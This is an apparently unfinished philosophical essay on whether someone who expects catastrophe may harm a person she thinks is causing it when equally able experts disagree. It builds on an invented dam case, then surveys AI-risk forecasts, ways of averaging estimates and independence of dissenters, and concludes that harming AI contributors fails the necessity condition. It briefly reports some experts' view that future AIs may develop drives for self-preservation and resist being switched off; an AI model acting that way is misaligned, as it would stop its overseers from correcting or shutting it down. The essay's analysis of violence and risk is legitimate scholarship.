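# Expert Disagreement and Permission to Harm: May One Act on a Belief That Equally Able Judges Reject?

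## What is the question, and what does it assume?

Philosophers call it peer disagreement when people with the same information and the same ability to judge it reach different conclusions. Most writing on the subject is about what such people should believe once they learn of each other's views. The ethics of defensive harm is a separate field, concerned with when one person may injure another to protect someone from a threat. Both fields bear on whether someone who expects a disaster may hurt the person they think is about to cause it, when there is no other way left to prevent it but equally able judges do not expect it to happen. The question has some practical importance because experts disagree widely about how likely artificial intelligence (AI) is to cause a catastrophe. It is easier to see in a simpler, invented case.

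### The dam

An engineer has studied the plans, the rock and the instrument readings of a new dam. She thinks there is a 60% chance that filling the reservoir will burst the dam and drown the town below. Nine other engineers, as well qualified as she is, have studied the same material and put the chance at 5%. One of the nine is the operator, who is about to close the outlet gates and let the water rise. She cannot change his mind. Nobody can warn the town in time, no court or official can step in, and only he can work the gates. May she injure him to stop the filling?

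A 5% risk is high for a town full of people, so the nine must have some reason to accept it. Suppose the valley is short of water and they think the risk is worth running. Without such a reason, the operator would be reckless by his own estimate, and the engineer could object to his actions without disputing any of his figures.

The remaining stipulations are artificial, and they matter more. In practice, an alarmed engineer can go to a regulator, a court, a newspaper or the town itself. If any of these might work, she is not permitted to injure the operator, however sure she is, and the dispute among the experts is irrelevant. The thought experiment excludes these options only to isolate the question of disagreement.

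### What the nine dissenters could do to her belief

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. The engineer's credence that the dam will burst is 0.6 and the operator's is 0.05. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) counts any such difference as a disagreement, though it describes this usage as slightly artificial. The usage suits the dam case, where nobody is certain and the engineer and operator disagree about how much risk there is.

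An epistemic peer is someone as well informed as oneself on a given question and as able to judge the evidence, and so about as likely to be right. Peers need not match in every respect. One of the nine may know more geology but have spent less time on the readings, and these differences may cancel out. Cosker-Rowland (2017), in *The epistemology of moral disagreement*, argues that what matters is how likely each person is to be right. A professional mathematician has far more skill than an amateur but is no more likely to get 4 × 12 right, so the two are peers on that question.

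The word also has a stricter sense, in which two people must be equally likely to be right when they disagree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on disagreement gives the example of two students, Janice and Danny, whose homework answers sometimes differ. When they differed in the past, each was right 40% of the time and both were wrong the other 20%, so Danny has no reason to expect that he will be the one who is right next time. By contrast, someone who is very sure that the planet is warming may think an acquaintance equally reliable on the matter and expect the acquaintance to agree. If the acquaintance disagreed, she would put the chance that she herself is right at 95%. Before anyone named a figure, the engineer thought the nine were as likely to be right as she was. Philosophers of disagreement argue in large part about whether she must now treat them as Danny treats Janice.

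Conciliationism is the view that people who learn that a peer disagrees with them must move their opinion towards the peer's. On its best-known version, the equal weight view, two peers should each adopt the average of their opinions. The engineer would drop to (0.60 + 0.05) / 2, or 32.5%, if she averaged with the operator alone. She would drop to (0.60 + 9 × 0.05) / 10, or 10.5%, if she averaged with all nine, provided that each reached 5% separately and all ten opinions count the same. Averaging the logarithms of all ten odds, another common method, gives about 7%.

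The engineer is also outnumbered. Cosker-Rowland imagines a large group of friends who each work out their share of a restaurant bill. Nearly all of them arrive at the same figure, and the best explanation for the one friend who doesn't is that she made a mistake. The engineer is in that friend's position. *Applying Moral Caution in the Face of Disagreement* argues that where experts have one clearly dominant view, it is reasonable to adopt it even without examining the evidence. A conciliationist can therefore readily conclude that the engineer should stop thinking the dam will probably burst.

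The steadfast view is that it can be rational to keep one's opinion after learning that a peer disagrees. On this view, the engineer might rationally stay at 60%, but she could still be wrong about the dam.

This dispute involves a distinction between first-order and higher-order evidence. First-order evidence bears directly on the disputed claim, as the rock cores, the seepage measurements and the strength of the concrete do here. Higher-order evidence bears on whether one has judged the first-order evidence well. The engineer might discover, for instance, that she did her calculations at the end of a thirty-hour shift. Christensen (2010), in *Higher-Order Evidence*, contrasts this with an updated weather forecast, which may oblige someone to lower her credence in sun tomorrow but does not suggest that she reasoned badly before. The dissent of the other nine engineers looks mostly higher-order.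 All ten saw the same cores, so she learns nothing new about the rock from their dissent, but it gives her a reason to wonder whether she misread the rock. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence*, many epistemologists hold that such evidence can rationally affect beliefs about the world as well.

A defeater is a consideration that removes a justification or permission one would otherwise have. Learning that the cores came from a different valley would defeat the engineer's justification for the 60%. If conciliationists are right, the dissent of the nine may do the same. The harder possibility is that her belief remains justified but the dissent defeats her permission to act on it.

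### When one person may harm another in defence

A permission is more than an excuse. Hereth (2023), in *Moral Excuse to the Pacifist's Rescue*, distinguishes justification from excuse in the usual way. A justified act is one the agent may do, while an excused act is wrong but the agent does not deserve blame for it. An engineer who panicked and struck the operator might have an excuse, but the dam case is about permission. Hereth defends pacifism, on which physically harming people without their consent is never permissible. If that is right, the engineer never had a permission for the nine to remove. The question assumes, as most moral philosophers and legal systems do, that some defensive harm is permissible.

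The conditions are fairly standard, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) sets them out. There must be an unjust threat, one to people who have done nothing to lose their protection against it. The person harmed must be liable to defensive harm, meaning that he bears enough responsibility for the threat that the harm needed to stop it would not wrong him. Necessity requires that the defender has no less harmful way to stop the threat. It also depends on the odds of success, so a gentler measure with a good chance of working can rule out a harsher one that is somewhat more likely to work. Proportionality requires that the harm is not excessive for what it prevents.

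In the dam case, liability is the one in doubt. The operator is sincere and careful, and eight of his colleagues agree with him. *Defensive Liability Without Culpability* (Bazargan 2016) calls people in his position "minimally responsible threateners", a group that includes those who are justified but mistaken in believing that a risky activity will do no wrongful harm. Some theorists require culpability for liability, and on their account the operator is not liable even if the dam would burst. Jeff McMahan requires only moral responsibility. He argues that a careful driver whose car goes out of control is liable because she chose an activity that she knew carried some risk. The operator knows of a 5% risk, far above the driver's, so he too would be liable on McMahan's account. Judith Jarvis Thomson requires even less. On her account, the operator is liable if he will in fact violate the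 townspeople's rights.

Liability does not settle the matter either, since, as Jonathan Quong warns, it is not the same as permissibility all things considered. Someone who thinks the operator is not liable could still try to justify harming him as the lesser evil. On that justification, the operator keeps his right not to be harmed, but a much greater good outweighs it.

All of these conditions depend on whether the dam would burst. If it would hold, the operator threatens nobody, no harm to him is necessary, and the engineer would be assaulting an innocent man. *Not knowing everything that matters*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, reports Derek Parfit's distinctions between senses of "wrong", which help here. An act is wrong in the fact-relative sense if it would be wrong in the ordinary sense if we knew all the morally relevant facts. For the evidence-relative sense, one imagines instead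 that the agent holds every belief for which her evidence provides decisive reasons, and that all these beliefs are true. The act is wrong in this sense if it would then be wrong in the ordinary one.

Disagreement cannot change fact-relative permission in the dam case, because the rock will hold or fail whatever the ten engineers think. It can change only evidence-relative permission, because the opinions of the other nine are part of the engineer's evidence. The theory of evidence-relative permission is also less developed. Most work on defensive harm, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on self-defence acknowledges, has dealt with the fact-relative question, though the literature on uncertainty is growing. Parfit's definition also does not neatly fit a credence of 60%, since such evidence gives the engineer a probability but no decisive reason to believe that the dam will burst.

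A permission to harm a particular person seems to need more than a favourable balance of expected deaths. Suppose a thousand people live in the town. Leaving aside the value of the water, expected deaths are 600 at a credence of 60%, 105 at 10.5%, and 50 at 5%. An injury to one man looks small beside any of these figures. But if that were enough to permit it, each of his eight colleagues could injure him too, on the basis of their own 5% credence, and hardly anyone would accept that. The permission also seems to need good enough evidence that this man poses an unjust threat, and the dissent of equally able judges could plausibly bear on whether the engineer has that evidence.

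### Three claims about dissent

It is easy to run together three things that someone might mean by telling the engineer to heed her colleagues.

- **The belief claim:** their dissent should change her belief about the dam.
- **The indirect claim:** their dissent should change what she does, by changing what she believes.
- **The direct claim:** their dissent should change what she does even if her belief rightly stays where it was.

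The belief claim is conciliationism applied to the dam. By itself, it does not settle what she may do. She can suspend judgement on a claim or hold any credence between 0 and 1, but she must either act or not act, and if she keeps deliberating, the reservoir continues to fill.

The indirect claim requires a principle that ties permissible action to justified belief. Cosker-Rowland discusses the principle that an act is not permissible if we are not justified in believing that it is. Suppose Penny, a police officer at a shooting range, is about to fire at a target. She is not justified in believing that no cleaner is moving about behind it, so it seems she may not fire. Pedersen (2018) argues in *Non-rational action in the face of disagreement* that carrying out a goal-directed action rationally requires a sufficiently high credence that the conditions for its success hold, and that a peer's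 disagreement can defeat that credence. In both arguments, disagreement bears on action by undermining a belief or a credence. If the disagreement does not undermine the engineer's 60%, the nine have not yet given her a reason of this kind to hold back.

Cosker-Rowland's principle concerns the belief that an act is permissible, not the belief about the dam. The engineer might rationally be 60% confident in her belief about the dam and still not be justified in believing that she may injure the operator, because there is a 40% chance that he is harmless. That is a good reason for restraint, but she would have the same reason if she had never met the other nine, so it does not show that their dissent matters.

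Comparing two engineers isolates the direct claim. Each rationally puts the risk that a dam will fail at 60%, and each faces an operator who is about to fill the reservoir. In the first case, nobody else competent has examined the dam except the operator, who has formed no estimate of the risk. In the second, nine peers have examined it and put the risk at 5%. The direct claim is that the second engineer may lack a permission to harm that the first has. If two such engineers always have the same permission, dissent matters only through its effect on belief, and the direct claim is false.

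The subject here is the direct claim, which has to assume that the steadfast view is right about at least some cases. Otherwise the second engineer could not rationally be 60% confident, and there would be nothing to compare. Defenders of the claim must also accept that, by her own rational estimate, the town will more likely than not drown if she holds back.

### From the dam to AI

The dam example is meant to resemble the dispute over AI. In both cases, someone gives a high probability to catastrophe, while many able people who know the same arguments give it a low one. Some of those people are doing the work that the first person fears. They are sincere, and most of them think the benefits are worth the risk. But the example differs from AI in at least three respects.

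Engineers can check their past judgments against which dams failed. No AI catastrophe of the kind in dispute has occurred, so nobody has a record of predicting one correctly, and it is much harder to tell whether two people are peers. This may matter less than it appears to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on disagreement treats such "unknown" cases as plausibly on a par with peer disagreement. It compares them to cases where we cannot tell which of two people is heavier, and reasonably decide much as we would if they weighed the same. A missing track record gives the worried person no special reason to trust herself over the others.

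The stakes in AI are global and include the lives of the dissenters and the people building the systems. Stakes this large worsen the problem with using expected deaths to justify harming someone, even though they may seem to make the harm easier to justify. With eight billion lives at stake, a credence of one in a million yields 8,000 expected deaths. If that were enough, people could justify almost any injury by citing almost any fear.

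The last difference is that only one man can fill the reservoir, whereas thousands of people in rival companies and countries work on AI. Philosophers have discussed a case in which 110 helpers each pour a litre of water into a bath where a villain is drowning someone, though 100 litres would be enough. Some think that the victim may use lethal force against a helper even though no single litre makes a difference, but this holds only if harming the helper is necessary for her escape. Harming one contributor to AI would not avert the threat, because others would take over that person's work. Other options that the dam case rules out by stipulation, such as argument, publicity, courts and legislation, are also available. Harming a contributor therefore fails the necessity condition regardless of how many experts dissent. The case for a permission is much stronger in the dam example, and even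 if the engineer had one, it would not carry over to AI.

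## How far do experts disagree about AI catastrophe, and do they count as peers?

Expert opinion about AI is more spread out than in the dam case, where nine engineers agree on one figure and a tenth has another. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites one researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 99% and another who thinks it is effectively zero. Survey respondents give estimates at most points in between.

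### What researchers and forecasters estimate

The largest surveys come from AI Impacts, a research group that has questioned machine-learning researchers since 2016. It published its fourth survey in September 2026, though the answers date from December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, the group wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues. It received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 after removing those from people it had invited by mistake. On the general question of how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, the median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%.

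The mean is higher because a minority gave very high figures. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the researchers answered 1% or less and a quarter answered 25% or more. Someone who puts the risk at 60% is therefore well above most of the field, but the researchers do not all agree on 5%.

The median has also moved. It was 5% in the 2023 round, which *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) described as the largest survey of its kind. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argued that the question's framing made the danger look greater than it is. That may be so, but in the latest round AI Impacts used three wordings, and the pooled answers averaged 18.2%, almost the same as for the general question alone. The low response rate seems a bigger problem. About nine in ten of the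 people AI Impacts wrote to did not reply, and their views could differ in either direction. AI Impacts also thinks it reached too few researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at the venues it drew on.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, gets lower figures. It regularly questions a panel of AI experts and a group of "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked them how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of people alive die within five years. According to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article, the median expert put this at 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. The median superforecaster put it at 0.1%, 0.88% and 2.4% for the same years.

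The Forecasting Research Institute had asked about the same event in an earlier tournament, described in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. From June to October 2022, superforecasters and experts on various dangers to humanity tried to persuade one another. The tournament's figures for 2100 appear below beside the later ones.

| Who answered | When | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning researchers | December 2024 | Extinction or similar loss of power, no deadline | 10% |
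| AI experts in the tournament | 2022 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 12% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | The same | 2.1% |
| AI experts on the panel | May–June 2026 | The same | 5% |
| Superforecasters beside the panel | May–June 2026 | The same | 2.4% |

The experts' figure fell by more than half between 2022 and 2026, but the institute recruited the two groups separately, so the drop does not show that anyone became less worried. The AI Impacts researchers and the panel do not necessarily disagree either, because the first row of the table covers different outcomes from the others. It would include AI permanently taking power from humanity but leaving everyone alive, which the other rows would not. It would exclude a plague caused by AI that killed a billion people before humanity recovered, which the other rows would include.

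The gap between experts and superforecasters disappears when the harm is smaller. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. So the superforecasters expect AI to do serious harm but doubt that it will kill people on an enormous scale.

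A low threshold for what counts as catastrophic also explains some of the most alarming headlines. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds and gave 18 of them more than a 10% chance of a "catastrophic" outcome by 2030 if business went on as usual. Either a million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses would have qualified. Plausibility ratings are even harder to compare with probabilities, because a person can find a major risk very plausible and still think disaster unlikely. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an October 2026 survey of 103 researchers, 30.4% of whom found it very plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years.

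### What the two sides disagree about

Some of the disagreement is about how fast AI will improve. When the Forecasting Research Institute told its experts to assume slow progress up to 2030, their median probability of a catastrophe by 2100 was 2%. When it told them to assume rapid progress, with AI matching or surpassing the best humans at mental and physical tasks, the median was 10%. Two experts could agree about how dangerous such systems would be and still give different forecasts, because one doubts that anyone will build them soon.

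A forecast may also be low partly because the forecaster thinks someone might intervene. Some of the institute's forecasters expected smaller disasters to bring protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The dam operator's 5%, by contrast, is the chance of a burst if he fills the reservoir and nobody stops him. An AI expert who says 5% might say 20% if asked to assume that no government would intervene, and would then be much closer to the worried person than the survey suggests.

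In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to extract the reasoning about AI from 493 episodes of a long-running interview podcast, which yielded 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk. They then used the models to compare the arguments in pairs and identify "root" disagreements, those that would remain even if the two speakers settled everything else. About 40% of the roots concerned cause and effect, 26% forecasts, 19% present facts, and only 11% values. In one pair, both speakers regarded extinction as unacceptable and agreed about the current state of the technology. They differed mainly over whether AI would improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from its failures.

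Podcast guests are not a representative sample of the field, and the reasons they give in an interview may not be why they hold their views. Still, if the finding is roughly right, the dispute resembles the one at the dam. Both sides have seen much the same evidence and want to avoid the same outcome, but they interpret the evidence differently.

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether long discussion would bring agreement. Its *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes how it brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The median concerned participant gave a 32% chance that more than 60% of humanity would die within some five-year period before 2100, and the median sceptic gave 1%. Koçak and colleagues conclude that the exercise "yielded little convergence", though, like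 their own study, it suggested that the dispute was mostly not moral.

### Developers who accept that the danger is real

The operator in the dam case thinks the risk is small, but not everyone who builds AI thinks the same of AI. In 2023 a number of company leaders signed a public statement about extinction, and NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* lists some of them. The text, in the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, says that reducing this risk should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It gives no probability, so a person could sign it while thinking the risk was 1%.

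Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes a safety researcher at a leading AI company whose personal estimate, in September 2026, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%. This is far higher than the estimate from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose median expert gave a 2% chance by 2050 to a less severe event, one that most of humanity could survive. People at the companies may also expect faster progress. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, report that the great majority of the panel's forecasts fall far short of what leaders of AI companies say about imminent superintelligence.

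Suppose the operator also put the chance of the dam bursting at 60% but planned to fill the reservoir anyway. He and the engineer would then agree about the danger but disagree about whether he may impose it on the town. That might depend on how badly the valley needs water, whether the townspeople have consented, or whether someone else would close the gates if he refused. The other eight engineers' views might still give her reason to doubt her estimate, but his would not. Similarly, when a developer concedes a large risk, the dispute is more about whether the developer may take that risk than about how large it is. The concession does not make it permissible to harm the developer, because that would still fail the necessity condition.

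### Who is an expert on something that has never happened?

Machine-learning researchers know best how present systems work, which helps answer part of the question, but their forecasts are not very stable. In the latest AI Impacts survey, they gave an even chance that by 2042 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Asked when it would be possible to automate every occupation, they gave 2098. One would expect the second date to follow soon after the first, but they are 56 years apart, and Portfolio reports that the team that ran the survey is not sure why. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that framing effects of this kind are common in expert surveys. It also warns that such surveys may include too many people who are optimistic about what their field can achieve.

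Unlike most experts on the future, superforecasters have demonstrated their skill. But they acquired it on questions that resolve within months or a few years, so they could learn when they were wrong and correct their habits. Nobody can yet show that this skill extends to events late in the century, or to a kind of event that has never occurred.

Safety researchers have thought longest about how a catastrophe might happen. Field's survey of 111 AI experts suggests that many experts outside safety research have not studied the arguments. Only 21% of respondents said they knew at least fairly well what instrumental convergence is, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. It is the idea that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. People who knew such ideas worried more. Among those who knew about scalable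 oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

Field may be right that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research, but the evidence is weak. Among his respondents, the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinion. The causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. The short passage Field gave respondents to read, in most cases an argument about the dangers of advanced technology, had no clear effect on their views. The sceptics in the 2023 collaboration mostly stayed sceptical after two months of arguing with people who disagreed with them. Safety researchers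 have gaps in their knowledge too. Those in Field's sample knew less than the other respondents about some standard machine-learning concepts, though there were only about ten of them.

Some experts doubt that anyone can quantify the risk. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, as saying that a 10% chance of human extinction within a decade is not unreasonable, but also that "Nobody knows how to estimate it". Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* quotes Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who objects that scientific claims must be falsifiable and compares predictions of doom to religious arguments. Her objection differs from a low estimate because it applies to low estimates too, just as an engineer who said that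 nobody could calculate the risk from the dam would be criticising the 5% as well as the 60%.

These groups are hard to rank because each knows something the others don't, and there is no track record by which to compare them. The worried person has not shown that the dissenters are her equals, but she has no good reason to think them worse judges either.

### Elga's argument that opponents are rarely peers

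She may think she does have a reason, namely that they are wrong about so much else. Adam Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends the equal weight view but argues that people who accept it can keep many of their controversial opinions. His example is Ann and Beth, who are at opposite ends of the political spectrum. They disagree about abortion and about related questions, such as whether human beings have souls and how important rights are in ethics. On Elga's version of the view, Ann should ask how likely she would have thought Beth to be right if the two came to disagree. Since Ann thinks Beth is wrong about the related questions, she would have thought it unlikely. Beth is therefore not her peer in the strict sense, and Ann need not split the difference.

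This effect can be strong. Suppose a worried researcher meets a sceptic and thinks he is equally likely to be a good judge, who gets 80% of such questions right, or a poor one, who gets 40% right. They disagree on four related questions, and she assumes her own answers are correct. A poor judge is three times as likely as a good one to get any one question wrong (60% against 20%). If errors on the four questions are independent for each kind of judge, the odds that he is a poor judge rise from even to 81 to 1 (3 × 3 × 3 × 3). She would then have little reason to consult him on a fifth question, whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

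The dispute about AI seems to fit this pattern. Field found that opinions cluster. Experts who think the risks are overstated also tend to think that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own and that we can always turn them off. Other experts expect AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and tend to think that researchers should worry about catastrophe. A worried researcher will probably disagree with someone from the first cluster about most of these questions.

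But clustering also weakens the argument, because the related disagreements may all come from one source. If the sceptic denies that AI systems will have goals, he will also deny that they will resist being switched off. He has then made at most one mistake, so the researcher should multiply by three only once, which leaves a one in four chance that he is a good judge. Koçak and colleagues counted both the disagreements and their roots. In the arguments about existential risk, each pair with at least one point of disagreement had about 2.6 on average, of which only about 1.7 were roots. In the pair described above, four of the points followed from a disagreement about whether AI will improve gradually.

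A more general objection is that Elga makes it too easy to dismiss critics. The sceptic can take his own four answers to be correct and conclude, at the same odds of 81 to 1, that the worried researcher is the poor judge. At least one of them is badly mistaken, and neither can find out who from the calculation. Worse, on Elga's view, the more someone's outlook differs from everyone else's, the fewer people she has to listen to. A man who believes that the earth is flat shouldn't be reassured by the fact that he also disagrees with geographers about gravity, satellites and the honesty of pilots.

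Christensen and others hold that one should assess a critic's reliability without using the disputed reasoning. Elga replies that in cases like Ann and Beth's, this would leave too little to base the assessment on. If Ann has to ignore abortion and every question connected to it, she may have no definite opinion about how well Beth judges such questions.

This is a fair point about ethics, but in the AI dispute there is more evidence for judging who is a peer. Both sides can check who has read the relevant work, whose short-range predictions about AI came true, and who changed their mind when the evidence changed. AI Impacts' respondents estimated when machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. Their median date was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2042 in the latest one. The change suggests that the earlier respondents underestimated the pace of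 progress, which a sceptic about catastrophe can accept, but it does not show that they also underestimated the danger. Such checks will sometimes show that a particular dissenter is not a peer, but they are unlikely to disqualify every dissenter. Someone who is considering whether to harm another person also has particular reason not to let her own disputed views decide whose objections count.

### Dissenters who are not independent

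Several good judges may provide little more evidence than one if they all rely on the same source. Suppose the nine engineers all got their 5% from the same computer program, and the program contains the wrong value for the strength of the rock. Because they all relied on one calculation, the engineer has about as much reason to doubt herself as if she had met only one of them. If each had worked separately from the readings, all nine would be very unlikely to make the same error.

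Most cases lie in between. A standard formula in statistics says how many independent opinions a group is worth if every pair of its members makes errors with the same correlation, written ρ, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err together:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With nine engineers and a correlation of 0.5, this gives 9 / 5, or 1.8. Each additional person raises the result by less, and it can never exceed 1/ρ. If the errors of AI Impacts' 1,580 respondents had a correlation of only 0.1, their answers would be worth about ten independent ones. Nobody has measured the real correlation, but it is probably not zero, because machine-learning researchers attend the same conferences and read the same papers, and many work for firms that profit from AI or hope to.

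An extreme case comes from *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), which put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models from 33 developers. The 10% in its title matches the researchers' latest median. But language models learn from overlapping collections of human writing, including writing about these surveys, so their answers can't confirm the researchers' answer.

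A copied opinion can still be evidence. If one of the nine took the 5% from a colleague but would have noticed a serious mistake, her agreement is some evidence that there was none. How much each dissenter's opinion counts depends on how much less likely she would have been to say 5% if 5% were wrong.

The worried person has to ask this about her allies as well. People who fear an AI catastrophe also read the same books and forums and learn from one another, and many chose to work on AI safety because they were already afraid. Most of the safety researchers in Field's survey came from a single fellowship programme. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event on the subject, asked before it began, put the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment at 50.5% on average. The question's wording differed slightly from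 AI Impacts', but the obvious explanation for the high average is that worried people are more likely to attend such an event. Someone who put the risk at 60% would have found many people there who agreed with her, but their agreement should hardly have raised her confidence.

Applying the discount equally to both camps still tends to help the smaller one. Suppose the engineer has three allies, so that four engineers say 60% and nine say 5%. If the correlation within each camp is 0.5, the nine count as 1.8 independent opinions and the four as 1.6, which almost eliminates a majority of more than two to one. But if her three allies all learned to read rock cores from her, the correlation in her camp might be 0.9. The four would then count as 1.1 independent opinions, barely more than she does alone.

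## Can a high estimate stay rational when experts dissent?

The usual argument for moving towards one's critics starts with an example from Christensen's *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007). He imagines that he and four friends agree to add a 20% tip to a dinner bill and split it evenly. He works out in his head that each of them owes $43, but one of the friends gets $45. The two have often done this before, and when they differed, each was right equally often. Neither is unusually tired, or more or less sure than usual. Christensen thinks he should now be about as confident in $45 as in $43. He should adjust his confidence in each answer rather than settle on $44, which neither of them got.

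*More Hope for Conciliationism* (Justin 2025) helps to explain this with a similar case, in which two copy-editors count the mistakes in the same articles. They agree and are right 80% of the time, agree and are wrong 10% of the time, and disagree the other 10%, when each is right in half the cases. Before they compare counts, either can be 85% confident in her own. If they then disagree, she learns that at least one of them is wrong and that this is one of the cases in which she is right only half the time.

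Nothing can settle the dispute about the dam in time the way a calculator can settle the bill, so Christensen's other example is a closer match. Two weather forecasters with equally good records study the same data and know the same models, but applying the models depends partly on judging which situations are similar. One puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 55% and the other at 45%. Neither figure is plainly wrong, and tomorrow's weather won't show which was better. Christensen still thinks the first forecaster should lower her estimate, unless she has some special reason to think she had an advantage this time.

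### Setting the disputed reasoning aside

The engineer might claim such an advantage by reasoning that the dam will probably burst, that the nine deny it, and that they have therefore misjudged it. In *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, Christensen defends a principle called Independence, which rules this out by requiring her to assess the nine without using the reasoning in dispute. Without some such principle, a person who knew little about dams could dismiss any number of engineers on the ground that they were wrong.

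Elga gives another reason, which Justin applies to the copy-editors. Suppose one editor could be 70% confident that she was right whenever the two disagreed. After 100 disagreements, she could conclude that she had been right in about 70 of them and was clearly the better editor, even though nobody had checked the articles.

The philosopher Thomas Kelly objects that Independence protects absurd opinions. In Justin's version of his example, a copy-editor's colleague, who seems to know as much history as she does, says that the Black Death never happened. She surely need not doubt that it did, yet Independence seems to make her set aside the evidence that shows he is wrong. Christensen answers that she has other grounds for discounting him, because sane, educated people hardly ever make mistakes that large, so he is probably joking, drunk or paying off a bet. Justin prefers to narrow the principle.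 If the two are peers about common historical knowledge, she has to set aside only that, and she can still rely on a magazine article about the plague that she has just read. Justin concedes that it is unclear where common knowledge ends.

Neither answer helps the engineer much. Her own estimate leaves a 40% chance that the dam will hold, so she can't conclude that a colleague who puts the risk of failure at 5% is drunk or joking. The same goes for someone who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 60%. She may think a colleague who says 5% is mistaken, but it would be an ordinary mistake that she could have made herself.

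### What the averages assume

If the engineer has to move, the amount depends on how she combines the estimates.

| Method | One dissenter at 5% | Nine dissenters at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Straight average of all the estimates | 32.5% | 10.5% |
| Average of the log-odds | about 22% | about 7% |
| Splitting the difference with each dissenter in turn | 32.5% | about 5.1% |

A straight average makes sense if the engineer thinks that one of the estimates is the one the evidence supports, and that each is equally likely to be that one. With nine dissenters, she gives 5% a nine in ten chance of being right and 60% a one in ten chance, so the average is 10.5%.

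The second method works with odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Her odds on a burst are 0.6 / 0.4, or 1.5, and the operator's are 0.05 / 0.95, or 1/19. Averaging the logarithms of the odds amounts to multiplying all the odds together and taking the root:

- one dissenter: √(1.5 × 1/19) ≈ 0.28, and 0.28 / 1.28 ≈ 22%
- nine dissenters: the tenth root of 1.5 × (1/19)⁹ ≈ 0.074, and 0.074 / 1.074 ≈ 7%

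This suits someone who thinks people go wrong by giving evidence too much or too little weight, and that they are as likely to overstate the odds by a given factor as to understate them by the same factor.

The two methods differ most when someone's estimate is extreme. If the operator alone dissented and put the risk at 0.01%, a straight average with the engineer's 60% would still be 30%, but the log-odds method would give 1.2%. If he put it at exactly zero, the log-odds method would give zero, however many engineers disagreed with him. This matters for AI because a few experts think the chance of catastrophe is effectively nil. A straight average of one's own estimate with those of the AI Impacts respondents would give their mean of 18.3%, which is far below 60% but still worrying. The log-odds method would give zero if even one respondent had answered 0%.

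The log-odds method works better when new evidence arrives. Suppose a fresh seepage reading multiplies the odds of a burst by four. If the engineer and the operator take a straight average of their estimates and then adjust for the reading, they reach 66%. If they each adjust first and then average, they reach 52%. It seems wrong that the order should matter, and with log-odds they reach 53% either way. Order also affects the last method in the table. Someone who splits the difference with each colleague in turn gives the most weight to the last one, so she should record the original estimates and combine them all at once.

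Straight averaging can also produce credences that don't add up to 100%, as Justin reports from work by Jehle and Fitelson. Suppose the engineer's 60% combines a 50% chance that the foundation will fail with a 10% chance that the spillway will, leaving 40% for the dam holding. She regards the operator as her peer on foundations only, and he gives foundation failure 3%. If she averages only that figure, it falls to 26.5% and her total to 76.5%. She then has to raise at least one of the other two, and the formula doesn't determine which.

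An average can't be lower than the lowest estimate in it, but sometimes the right answer may be. Christensen describes someone who is at first almost certain of a claim, lowers his confidence to 92% because he knows he makes mistakes, and then learns that a peer has independently reached 91%. He should probably raise his confidence above 92%, because it is now less likely that he made a mistake. Similarly, if the nine engineers worked separately and each raised their estimate to 5% to allow for their own errors, their agreement is a reason to go below 5%. Conciliationists can therefore agree that the engineer should lower her estimate substantially while disagreeing about how far.

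### Does the original evidence still count?

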